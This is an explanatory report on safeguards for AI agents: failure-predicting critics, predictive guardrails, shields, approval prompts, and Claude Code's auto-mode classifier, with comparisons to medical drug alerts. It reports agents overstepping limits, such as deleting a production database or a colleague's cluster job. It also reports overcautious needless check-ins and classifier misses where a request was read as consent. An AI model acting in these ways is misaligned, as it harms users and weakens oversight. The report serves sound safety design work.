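When a safeguard stops a chat answer, the user loses some text, but an interrupted agent may already have changed files, sent messages or started a payment. The agent usually has to continue from there, so the result depends on how it responds to the interruption as well as on whether the alarm was right.

### An accurate critic that made agents worse

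Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested a critic, a small model that reads an agent's steps and estimates the probability that the task will fail. They trained it on 7,636 steps from earlier runs, each labelled with the run's final outcome. On new tasks its AUROC was 0.94, which means it scores a random step from a failing run higher than a random step from a successful run about 94% of the time.

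When the critic put the probability of failure above 60%, the system either rolled back the agent's latest action and let it try again, or left the action in place and appended a warning. The warning said that the critic predicted failure and that the agent should reconsider. The system could intervene about three times per task. The researchers tried both methods with the critic's raw scores and with scores corrected for overconfidence, which gave four variants.

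They used three benchmarks: HotPotQA (100 questions that require combining several facts), GAIA (30 harder tasks that involve web searches and other tools) and ALFWorld (202 household chores in a simulator). The table shows each agent's success rate without the critic and with the best of the four variants.

| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
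| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

MiniMax-M2.1's score on GAIA fell by 30 percentage points even with the best variant, and by more than 34 with the worst. The largest gain was 2.8 points, on chores that the agent nearly always failed anyway. This is close to the smallest effect the test could detect, so Vasudev and colleagues treat it as evidence of the effect's direction, not its precise size.

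The damage came from early interruptions. In every case where the intervention spoiled a task, the agent would have succeeded within its first two steps. In one task, the agent had to name the star of *Roseanne* who appears in *Scream 2*. It had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf, at the start. The critic intervened, the agent began searching, the critic intervened again, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. On HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 left 3.3% of questions unanswered without the critic and 46.1% with it.

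Better predictions would not have helped much. On HotPotQA, the critic's interruptions lowered Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 57% to 51%, and interrupting at random, equally often, lowered it to 49%. A critic 23 times larger was no more accurate. If the critic had intervened only in runs that were going to fail, success would have risen by 4 to 8 points. Longer warnings that explained the problem helped Qwen-3-8B a little but reduced MiniMax-M2.1's success from 37% to 25%. The agent's own model wrote these explanations, so they contained no new information.

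Running the agent twice and keeping the better result would have raised success by 7 to 11 points, if someone could always tell which result was better. This suits answering questions, but an agent that tries twice to send an email may send two emails. Running the agent twice works only if the operator can discard everything the rejected run did, for example by keeping changes in a holding area as YoloFS does.

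### When an interruption is worthwhile

Let *p* be the share of tasks the agent fails without any intervention. The recovery rate *r* is the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and the disruption rate *d* is the share of successes that it spoils. Out of all tasks, the intervention rescues *pr* and spoils (1 − *p*)*d*, so the success rate changes by

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*.

This is positive when *pr* + *pd* > *d*, which means

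*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*).

Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring the three rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, with and without the intervention, and using the intervention only if *p* is comfortably above the threshold. In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld with Qwen-3-8B, *p* was 89%, *r* was 12% and *d* was 56%. The threshold is 0.56/0.68, or 82%, so intervening should help. The expected gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 points, close to the 4.7 points measured in the pilot.

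If the same intervention is used on an agent that fails only 36% of its tasks, as MiniMax-M2.1 did on HotPotQA, the success rate changes by 0.36 × 0.12 − 0.64 × 0.56, a loss of almost 32 percentage points. The intervention has fewer failures to correct and disrupts many more tasks that would have succeeded.

The pilot was small, so its estimates are rough. The figures are consistent with three runs of each task, in which the agent succeeded 16 times out of 150 without the critic and the intervention spoiled 9 of those successes. With so few successes, the true disruption rate could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 77%, which puts the threshold between about 73% and 87%. The 89% failure rate is only just above that range.

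The rates also depend on the agent and the kind of task, so a pilot on trivia questions may be a poor guide to how a coding agent will respond. The paper's counts are hard to reconcile with its success rates. For HotPotQA and GAIA together, it lists 66 rescued and 31 spoiled runs for Qwen-3-8B, which would be a net gain, but the model's success rate fell on both benchmarks. The overall success rates are therefore better evidence than the separate recovery and disruption rates.

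Operators who run their own pilot should include a second run without the critic, because agents often get different results on the same task. Keeping the better of two runs would have raised Qwen-3-8B's success on HotPotQA from 57% to 68%, so a second attempt alone would have fixed 11 of every 43 failures. Without that comparison, operators could wrongly credit the critic with such improvements. Running the critic in observe-only mode would show how often it would intervene, but not how the agent would respond.

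### When the failure would do harm

Vasudev and colleagues measured whether agents completed their tasks, but not whether they did any harm. An agent that deletes a customer's data while completing its task would therefore score better than one that gets a trivia question wrong. A safeguard against serious harm may be worth having even if it causes many tasks to fail.

Suppose a share *q* of runs would cause serious harm, and the intervention prevents it in a share *a* of those runs. Let *H* be the harm and *C* the cost of spoiling a task. If all the other runs would succeed, intervening is worthwhile when

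*qaH* > (1 − *q*)*dC*.

If 1 run in 1,000 would cause harm, the intervention prevents half of it, and *d* is 56% as in the ALFWorld pilot, the harm has to be about 1,100 times as bad as a spoiled task for the intervention to be worthwhile. A house fire is that much worse than an unfinished chore, but a badly formatted report isn't.

This calculation assumes that the interruption never causes harm. But a warning may lead an agent to try an unfamiliar, more dangerous route or leave something half-done. In the example, the interruption prevents harm in 1 of every 2,000 runs. If it also caused equally serious harm in more than 1 of every 2,000 safe runs, it would do more harm than good, no matter how large *H* is.

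A 50-task pilot can't measure rare harms. If 1 run in 1,000 is harmful, there is a 95% chance that none of the 50 will be. The pilot can show how many ordinary tasks the safeguard spoils, but to find out how much harm the safeguard prevents, the operator needs to test it on deliberately hazardous tasks.

### Predicting harm several steps ahead

Predictive guardrails such as ProbGuard estimate whether an agent is heading for harm, so that they can intervene before the dangerous action. In seven driving scenarios, at a setting that produced no false alarms, ProbGuard gave between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds of warning. The shortest was less than the 0.1 seconds the monitor takes to calculate. In one collision scenario the warning was 0.34 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost five metres.

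Wang and colleagues' stricter setting, which gave 38.66 seconds of warning, also raised an alarm in every safe run, and an intermediate setting raised one in 75% of safe runs. A driver would soon ignore such a monitor, and a car that braked at every alarm would be almost unusable.

In the household tests, the researchers compared stopping the agent with prompting it to reconsider. The monitor intervened when the predicted probability of staying safe fell below the level in the table.

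| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Reconsider below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |

Prompting the agent to reconsider was better on both measures than stopping it at the 50% level. Per 100 runs, stopping at the 90% level resulted in 11.5 fewer unsafe runs than reconsidering, but also 37.3 fewer completed tasks. Stopping at 90% is the better choice if an unsafe run is more than about 3.3 times as bad as an unfinished task, which is surely true of a kitchen fire. But the experiment ended when the agent stopped, whereas a real robot that stopped outside the kitchen would leave the stove on.

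*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for agents that use software tools. In one example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but the last one exposes confidential data.

DreamGuard keeps a compact numerical summary of the run so far. Before each action, it predicts how the action would change the summary and separately scores the immediate danger and the risk that has built up over several steps. It then allows, holds or blocks the action. The check takes 25 milliseconds on average, so it adds little delay.

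On SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up gradually, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs (apparently 26 of 27), on average 3.6 steps ahead. It also interrupted 3.7% of safe runs. These runs were held out of its training data, which included other runs from the same benchmark. On ASSE-Security, which covers data leaks, unauthorised access and similar problems and was not used in training, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in only 34.8% of unsafe runs and interrupted 9.8% of safe ones.

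The 34.8% figure understates the protection because it leaves out cases where DreamGuard blocked the hazardous action itself. Those blocks are also in time, since DreamGuard checks each action before it executes. It intervened at some point in 77.2% of unsafe runs, although some of those interventions may have come after the first hazardous action.

Lin and colleagues also attached DreamGuard to a working agent and gave it 100 cases from ASSE-Security with simulated tools. DreamGuard raised the number of unsafe cases that ended safely from 9 to 35 out of 48, and lowered the number of harmless tasks the agent completed from 49 to 47 out of 52. If 1 run in 1,000 were unsafe and these rates held, the guardrail would be worthwhile when the harm was at least about 70 times as bad as a spoiled task, compared with 1,100 times in the earlier example. The figure of 70 is very rough because it depends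 on two spoiled tasks.

### Steering before the point of no return

After an early warning, a safeguard can wait to intervene if a safe way out will still be available at the next step. Waiting avoids disrupting a run that may turn out well. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea from control theory, which engineers use to keep systems such as aircraft within safe limits.

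Their method starts with a margin, which measures how far the situation is from failure. For a car, this is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent with a budget, it is the budget minus the total in the cart. The value of a situation is the smallest margin that would occur if the agent did its best to stay safe from then on. The agent can still avoid failure if the value is zero or more, but not if it is negative. The point of no return is therefore the last moment before the value becomes negative.

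Suppose a shopping agent has a $50 budget, a cart with items costing $20, $15, $10, $10, $10, $10 and $5, and time to remove only two items before checkout. Removing the two most expensive items brings the total from $80 to $45, so the value is $5. Removing the $5 item first also brings the total closer to the budget, but the agent can then get no lower than $55 by removing the $20 item, so the value falls to −$5. The guardrail has to intervene before the agent removes the $5 item, even though the budget overrun comes later.

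At each step, the guardrail calculates the value that would remain after the agent's proposed action. If the action leaves a safe way out, the guardrail allows it. Otherwise, it replaces the action with the highest-value alternative, which it takes from a fallback policy trained to avoid failure. Refusing to act instead would be dangerous for a car approaching an obstacle at high speed.

Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model in simulators to estimate these values and choose the fallback actions. When it steered a simulated car by itself, it reached the goal in 77% of drives and failed in 19%. A version with exact information about the surroundings reached the goal in 85% and failed in 13%. In the shopping test, the trained model stayed within budget for seven of eight carts, up from five before training. GPT-4o also stayed within budget for seven, without special training.

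The researchers then used the guardrail to protect other driving agents and compared it with a monitor that could only stop them. The stopping monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended each drive before the crash. Its success rate was no higher than that of the unprotected agents. Adding a separately trained recovery policy hardly helped, because the monitor had learned to recognise actions that would cause a crash immediately, so its alarms often came too late for the car to steer away. A safeguard that hands control to a fallback has to raise the alarm early enough for that fallback to work.

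The trained guardrail made a similar mistake less often. It recognised 99% of the actions from which its fallback could recover, but only 56% of those from which it couldn't, so it often placed the point of no return too late. Operators can allow for this by intervening while the value is still slightly positive, though this means more interruptions. Even a guardrail that acts only when necessary may have to act often. When it advised a poor simulated driver, the failure rate fell from 55% to 25%, but the guardrail intervened in 62% of steps.

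The method needs a clear definition of failure and a realistic simulator in which the guardrail can learn the consequences of its actions. Both exist for simple driving and shopping tasks. It is much harder to simulate how a customer will react to an email or which other systems depend on a database, so for many office tasks nobody can yet calculate the point of no return this way.

### Limiting the choices or correcting them

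An operator can also reduce interruptions by limiting what the agent can choose. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, call a safeguard on the program's actions a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two kinds. A preemptive shield gives the program a list of safe actions to choose from at each step. A post-posed shield lets the program choose first and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. Both intervene before the program acts, so both are pre-emptive in the broader sense.

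The guardrail that Pandya and colleagues built is post-posed, as is the shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which leaves an allowed action alone and replaces a forbidden one with the best action still available. Nobody can list every safe option in advance for an agent that writes its own commands, but an operator can get part of the benefit of a preemptive shield by removing tools or permissions. For example, if an agent has read-only access to a database, deleting the database isn't an option when the agent plans.

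A shield's effect also depends on whether the program trained with it. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compares shields used during training with shields added afterwards. A program trained with the shield learns to do nearly as well as the shield allows. One trained without it may rely on unsafe actions, and correcting those can disrupt its whole strategy. This may partly explain why the critic did so much damage to MiniMax-M2.1, since nobody had trained the agent to work with it.

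However, training with a shield can make a program dependent on it. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), programs that had learned behind a shield without any feedback about unsafe actions committed more safety violations after researchers removed it than programs that had never had one. Penalising the program for each action the shield blocked helped it learn. Because of this risk of dependence, an operator shouldn't assume that an agent with a good record behind a guardrail will be safe without one.

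### Stopping halfway

An agent can see some problems before starting a task, such as an ambiguous instruction or a missing permission. Raising them at that point is usually better than abandoning the work partway. If an agent stops in the middle of moving customers to a new billing system, some of them may get two bills and others none.

Suppose that completing a flawed task would do 100 units of harm, declining it at the start would do 1, and stopping halfway would do 10 because someone has to repair the result. Declining is worthwhile if the probability of a flaw is above 1%, but stopping halfway is worthwhile only if it is above 10%. A 5% chance of a flaw is therefore a reason to decline the task at the start but not to stop halfway.

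This is consistent with the finding that early interruptions did the most damage, because the critic interrupted agents that already had the right answer, and its standard warning didn't identify any particular mistake. Pointing out a missing permission gives the user something to fix, just as the reason Claude Code's classifier attaches to a block helps the agent find another route. Raising every small doubt would still be a nuisance. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), Anthropic's account of how its models should behave, lists needless check-ins on simple agentic tasks among the faults of an overcautious model.

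The same document is more favourable to stopping. It asks Claude to comply when Anthropic genuinely tells it to pause or stop, and to express any disagreement instead of resisting. Askell and Carlsmith argue that this "null action" is rarely harmful and that the ability to invoke it is an important safety mechanism. The second reason is stronger for agents, because stopping partway through a migration or while driving a car is the kind of exception where stopping can do harm. People need to be able to stop an agent whose judgement may be wrong, even if some stops do damage, and they would lose that ability if the agent could refuse whenever it predicted damage.

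Operators can make stopping an agent less harmful by dividing its work into stages that each end in a consistent state. Databases do this with transactions, groups of changes that either all take effect or don't take effect at all. A series of payments can't be undone as easily. If the danger isn't immediate, the safeguard can let the agent finish the current payment, block the next one and give a person a list of those already sent.

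## Asking a person to approve each action

The user already knows what they wanted, whereas a critic or guardrail has to infer it. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Nothing in the command showed whether this was the right job. The user could have checked in a few seconds, and that time is worth spending to avoid destroying a colleague's work.

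Claude Code originally applied this reasoning to nearly everything and asked before it ran a command or changed a file. Zhong and colleagues describe users who switched off the prompts because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session. At ten seconds each, 200 prompts take 33 minutes. A user who clicks "approve" after one second saves most of that time, but the prompts then provide very little protection.

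Approval fatigue is the decline in attention of people who have to approve many actions. Doctors have a similar problem with computer alerts. Developers can't make up for this lapse in attention by reading the finished code carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code. A program can pass all its tests even though the agent deleted an unrelated folder or uploaded a password while writing it.

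### When OpenAI wants its models to ask

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, aims to keep the benefit of asking with fewer questions. Before a long task, the model and the user should agree on a scope that covers what the model may do, what it may spend or access, and when it must stop and ask. In one example, a user wants to book a business trip to London through a saved travel account. The model replies with a single list to confirm, including the flights, the hotel, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit. It can then make the bookings without asking about each one. It must not go beyond the agreed scope without approval, even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI also warns against a scope so narrow that users have to confirm trivial actions, because they may get into the habit of confirming everything.

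If a step is logically necessary for the request, the model should tell the user about it and carry on. If a step goes beyond what the request clearly implies, the model should ask. It should be especially careful with irreversible steps. When a user asks the model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails, the recommended reply is to offer to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead. This recommendation is debatable, since the user explicitly asked for deletion, but a mistake could be hard to undo and asking takes only a moment.

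When a model asks a person to confirm a sensitive or irreversible action, it should explain what information it will send and who will receive it. It should also say whether the recipient seems trustworthy and whether anything about the request is unusual.

When a request is unclear, the model should look for the answer in the conversation or the user's files before asking. If someone asks about popular colleges in Rochester, it should assume they mean the city in New York and mention the assumption, because the user can correct a wrong guess with one more message. A mistaken payment, or a text meant for a spouse but sent to an ex, may be impossible to undo, so the model should ask first. It can do preparatory work while it waits for an answer.

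Asking for approval requires someone who can answer. When a program will read the output, OpenAI tells the model to proceed despite some ambiguity. Users and developers can override that default, but not the rules on scope and side effects. An agent that is unsure whether to delete files and has nobody to ask should therefore leave them alone and report the problem.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to these rules in the later updates, the latest from August 2026. There is little public evidence on how well the models follow them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports 87% overall compliance for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but the test uses 596 short text conversations and doesn't yet cover agents.

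### How closely people read the prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, an automated check that replaces most approval prompts, the default for Claude Code's individual and team plans. It reported at the same time that users approved 97% of requests to take a single action, most of which were probably harmless, but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. The 39% rejection rate is hard to explain unless many users read the plans, though people may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design.

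Many users had also arranged not to be asked. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed practically anything, for example any Python script. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. In the 290 reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues collected, problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the action went through on automatic approval, and in 31 the user approved a prompt that gave too little information. (A few reports involved both.)

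Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published totals imply this split:

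| | Tester approved | Tester refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Classifier blocked | 800 | 137 |
| Classifier allowed | 110 | 6 |

Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused only 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, although testers who got through more prompts may have differed in other ways, such as working faster. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because even early in a session testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands.

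The experiment is seriously limited because a research vendor ran it for the company that sells the classifier, and the testers weren't working on their own code. The main reason to ask a person is that they know what they intended and care about the result, but the testers had little of that knowledge or concern. Someone looking at a command that would erase their own database might react differently. On the other hand, people who know they are in an evaluation may be more careful than usual, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to spot than a subtle one. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers catch mistakes in their own projects, but it is low enough that anyone who relies on prompts for every command should have to show that the prompts work.

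In the earlier calculation, a person who stopped 80% of harmful actions was worth asking when the probability of harm was between about 0.2% and 4%. With the same costs, if the person stops 13.6% of harmful actions and refuses 3% of harmless ones, the range shrinks to between 0.95% and 1.00%. If they stop only 5% of harmful actions, either allowing or blocking the action is better than asking at every probability of harm. The same is true in the off-switch game when the person overrules the robot at random.

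Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks each action by hand when working on production infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual checks work better.

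The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose the systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto-mode sessions. At the rates above, about six manual sessions and seven auto-mode sessions would be harmful, so auto mode would have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage among flagged sessions.

Independent studies support the general picture. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants said they weighed an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. How closely they checked also depended on trust and time pressure, they said. These are self-reports, and the experiment suggests that practice can be much less careful.

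Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some reviewed each action themselves, some relied on a model to review them, and others wrote rules in advance. In most cases where the agent overstepped, a person had explicitly approved the action. Rules written in advance blocked less of this behaviour than either kind of action-by-action review.

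### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, the Anthropic system described earlier, file reads and project edits go ahead, a two-stage classifier checks riskier actions, and the user takes over after repeated blocks. Claude Code also allows actions that match a narrow rule the user has written. It suspends broad rules, such as one that permits any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

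The classifier's fast filter is a language model that outputs only yes or no. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same evidence and reasons before deciding. When the classifier blocks an action, it sends the agent an instruction not to work around the block. If the agent reaches the limit on blocks and no user is present, the process ends.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that a persuasive but mistaken argument from the agent couldn't influence the decision. The drawback is that the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a search result from one it made up.

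There are a few actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of them has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. That extra step makes it harder to approve the action by reflex.

In Anthropic's tests, the reasoning check cut wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses from 6.6% to 17%. The check can only add to the misses because it doesn't review actions the fast filter allowed.

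In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or done as consent. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes), the classifier treated the request as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

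The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or it was flagged afterwards, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

No comparable figure exists for people on these 52 cases. This gap matters because a person's knowledge should help most in cases like these. A stranger can recognise a command that wipes a disk, but only the user knows whether "clean up" included rewriting the project's history. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

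The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constant confirmations don't keep people safe and that auto mode is better, but points out that it still missed 11% of the planted commands. He is more worried about malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, and wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on such attacks. In the meantime, he prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, a protection that doesn't depend on a person's attention or a classifier's judgement.

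### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users were already moving away from approving each action before auto mode became the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.)

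Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. People who approve every step rarely need to interrupt, so interruptions become more common when they let the agent work and step in if it makes a mistake. This is plausible, but a rise in interruptions doesn't by itself show that users are catching dangerous actions. When Claude classified the reasons for interruptions, the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some users wanted to do the next step themselves. The study also can't separate the effect of experience from differences between people who keep using the product and people who give up early.

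Interrupting works when a mistake develops slowly enough for someone to notice. A user can stop an agent that has spent five minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program and restore the old version from version control. An interruption would not have saved the PocketOS database, which an agent deleted in nine seconds. Users who run several agents at once, or leave one running overnight, can't rely on interruptions even for slow mistakes. They need a check before any action they couldn't reverse later.

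The agent can also stop to ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% to get approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that some of these questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed. An agent won't ask about a mistake it doesn't recognise, so these questions complement an outside check but can't replace it.

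### Fewer questions, with more in them

If a user's attention is limited, an operator should save it for decisions where the user knows something the system doesn't. The easiest prompts to remove are those for actions that can't do much damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach, cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%. But the sandbox has to be configured correctly, and a task that needs the network or another machine may not run inside it.

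Irreversible actions seem to be rare enough for an agent to ask a person to approve each one. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents on its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent would ask twice in every 250 actions, on average. This is a rough guide, because Claude classified the actions without seeing everything the customers' systems did afterwards, and because irreversible actions are much more common in some jobs than in others. An agent that answers customers' emails all day would need a different safeguard, such as a delay during which someone can cancel a message.

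An agent can combine many of the remaining questions into a plan for the user to approve. A user can judge from a plan whether the agent has understood the goal, which is hard to do from a single command. Approving a plan also takes one decision instead of dozens. But a plan can't include facts the agent hasn't discovered yet. "Delete the old branches" may look sensible before anyone knows that three of them contain unfinished work. Yan's experiment is another reason for caution, because people who wrote rules in advance failed to anticipate much of what the agent would do. A plan therefore needs an enforced limit, so that the agent has to ask the user again before it uses another tool, spends more or touches anything outside the agreed scope.

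The agent should ask again just before an irreversible step, when it knows exactly what the step will affect. A confirmation at the end of the task is too late if the agent has already sent money. Salerno and colleagues mention a study by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred confirmations during a task to a single one at the end, though this finding concerns what people like rather than how many errors they catch.

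Prompts often leave out information that the user needs, and more vigilance doesn't help when they do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". This looks routine, but the command runs whatever code is in that file, so a user who reads every word of the prompt still doesn't know what they are approving. Some products have shown only a request to allow an action, with no context.

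For the branch deletion, a useful prompt would be something like: "Delete 14 branches from the shared server? Three contain work that nobody has merged, and I can't restore it afterwards." The user could choose to delete all 14, delete only the 11 merged ones, remove only the copies on their own machine, or cancel. Before showing the prompt, the system would have to check which branches contain unmerged work. It should get this from the server rather than from the agent's description, because an agent that has misunderstood the task may also describe the consequences wrongly.

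The system also has to interpret the answer narrowly. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. Auto mode's classifier makes a similar mistake when it takes one earlier approval as consent for another action. If a user approves 30 deletions in a row, that is weak evidence that they want the 31st. A refusal can also be ambiguous, because the user may object to that command or to the whole approach. If the agent can't tell which, it may try to do the same thing another way. A prompt can list the two objections as separate answers.

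An agent should ask before sending messages to other people, even when the messages look harmless. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who reviews each comment that Claude writes on colleagues' code before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails. Both otherwise let the agent work by itself. A classifier can check a message for leaked passwords, but it can't easily determine whether the sender would want to send it to that particular colleague at that time.

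An operator can test whether its users read approval prompts by repeating the experiment on a small scale. With users' agreement, it could occasionally replace a prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous action, which would not run even if approved, and count how many people refuse. If most approve it, the operator shouldn't treat user approval as a safeguard when deciding what the agent may do.

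## Alerts, hard stops and enforced pauses: evidence from medicine and decision experiments

Hospitals had trouble with people not reading prompts long before coding agents existed. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact badly, the hospital's computer can show a warning, ask for a reason or refuse the order. Researchers have measured how doctors respond, and have also run experiments in which people had to wait, or give their own answer, before seeing an AI's advice.

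### From a notice to a hard stop

Medical alerts differ mainly in what the doctor has to do to continue.

| Alert | What the doctor has to do | Closest AI safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Passive notice | Nothing | A caution beside the answer |
| Soft stop | Close or acknowledge the alert | An approval prompt |
| Near-hard stop | Something deliberately inconvenient | A block that users can get around only by running the command themselves |
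| Hard stop | Give up the order | A block without exceptions |

Definitions of a hard stop differ. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses the term for any alert that the prescriber has to answer before continuing. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* reserves it for alerts that prevent a dangerous order, sometimes with an exception for doctors who consult a pharmacist or specialist. The North Carolina study also describes pre-filled defaults, such as a three-day supply of opioids, which influence the prescription without interrupting the prescriber.

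Doctors can override a soft stop, and often do. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined a year of alerts at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, where doctors overrode 6,551 of 7,098 alerts (92%).

Doctors who override a warning may still act on it. In Medina, the most common reasons for overriding were that the doctor would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%), as recommended. But choosing a reason takes a second, and the figures don't show whether the doctors did either. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that override rates for drug alerts can exceed 90%, and warns that frequent false alarms can make overriding a habit, so doctors miss real warnings.

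In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, doctors overrode far fewer alerts, 882 of 2,361 (37%). The alerts appeared only for patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers. The study's counts imply that doctors overrode 60% of alerts when the patient had a record of using such a drug and only 4% otherwise. They apparently took earlier use as evidence that the patient could tolerate the drug. If that is correct, the hospital could turn the alert off for those patients; otherwise, the alert should explain why earlier use isn't reassuring.

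### A trial of a near-hard stop

In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues tested a stronger alert for the combination of the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to have bleeding complications. Between August 2006 and February 2007, they assigned 1,981 clinicians at two medical centres in Philadelphia to either a near-hard stop or the usual procedure.

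HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* reports that clinicians in the near-hard-stop group had to phone the pharmacy before they could continue. It describes the usual procedure as a pop-up that clinicians could easily override, while Penn Medicine, the university's health system, describes it as an intervention by a pharmacist.

The clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for one drug or the other, which set off 342 alerts. Strom's team counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 near-hard stops (57%) and 20 of 148 alerts in the control group (14%).

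But four patients in the near-hard-stop group had to wait for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm. The university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because of these delays. The board had at first rejected the study because it thought the alert would so obviously work that withholding it from a control group would be unethical.

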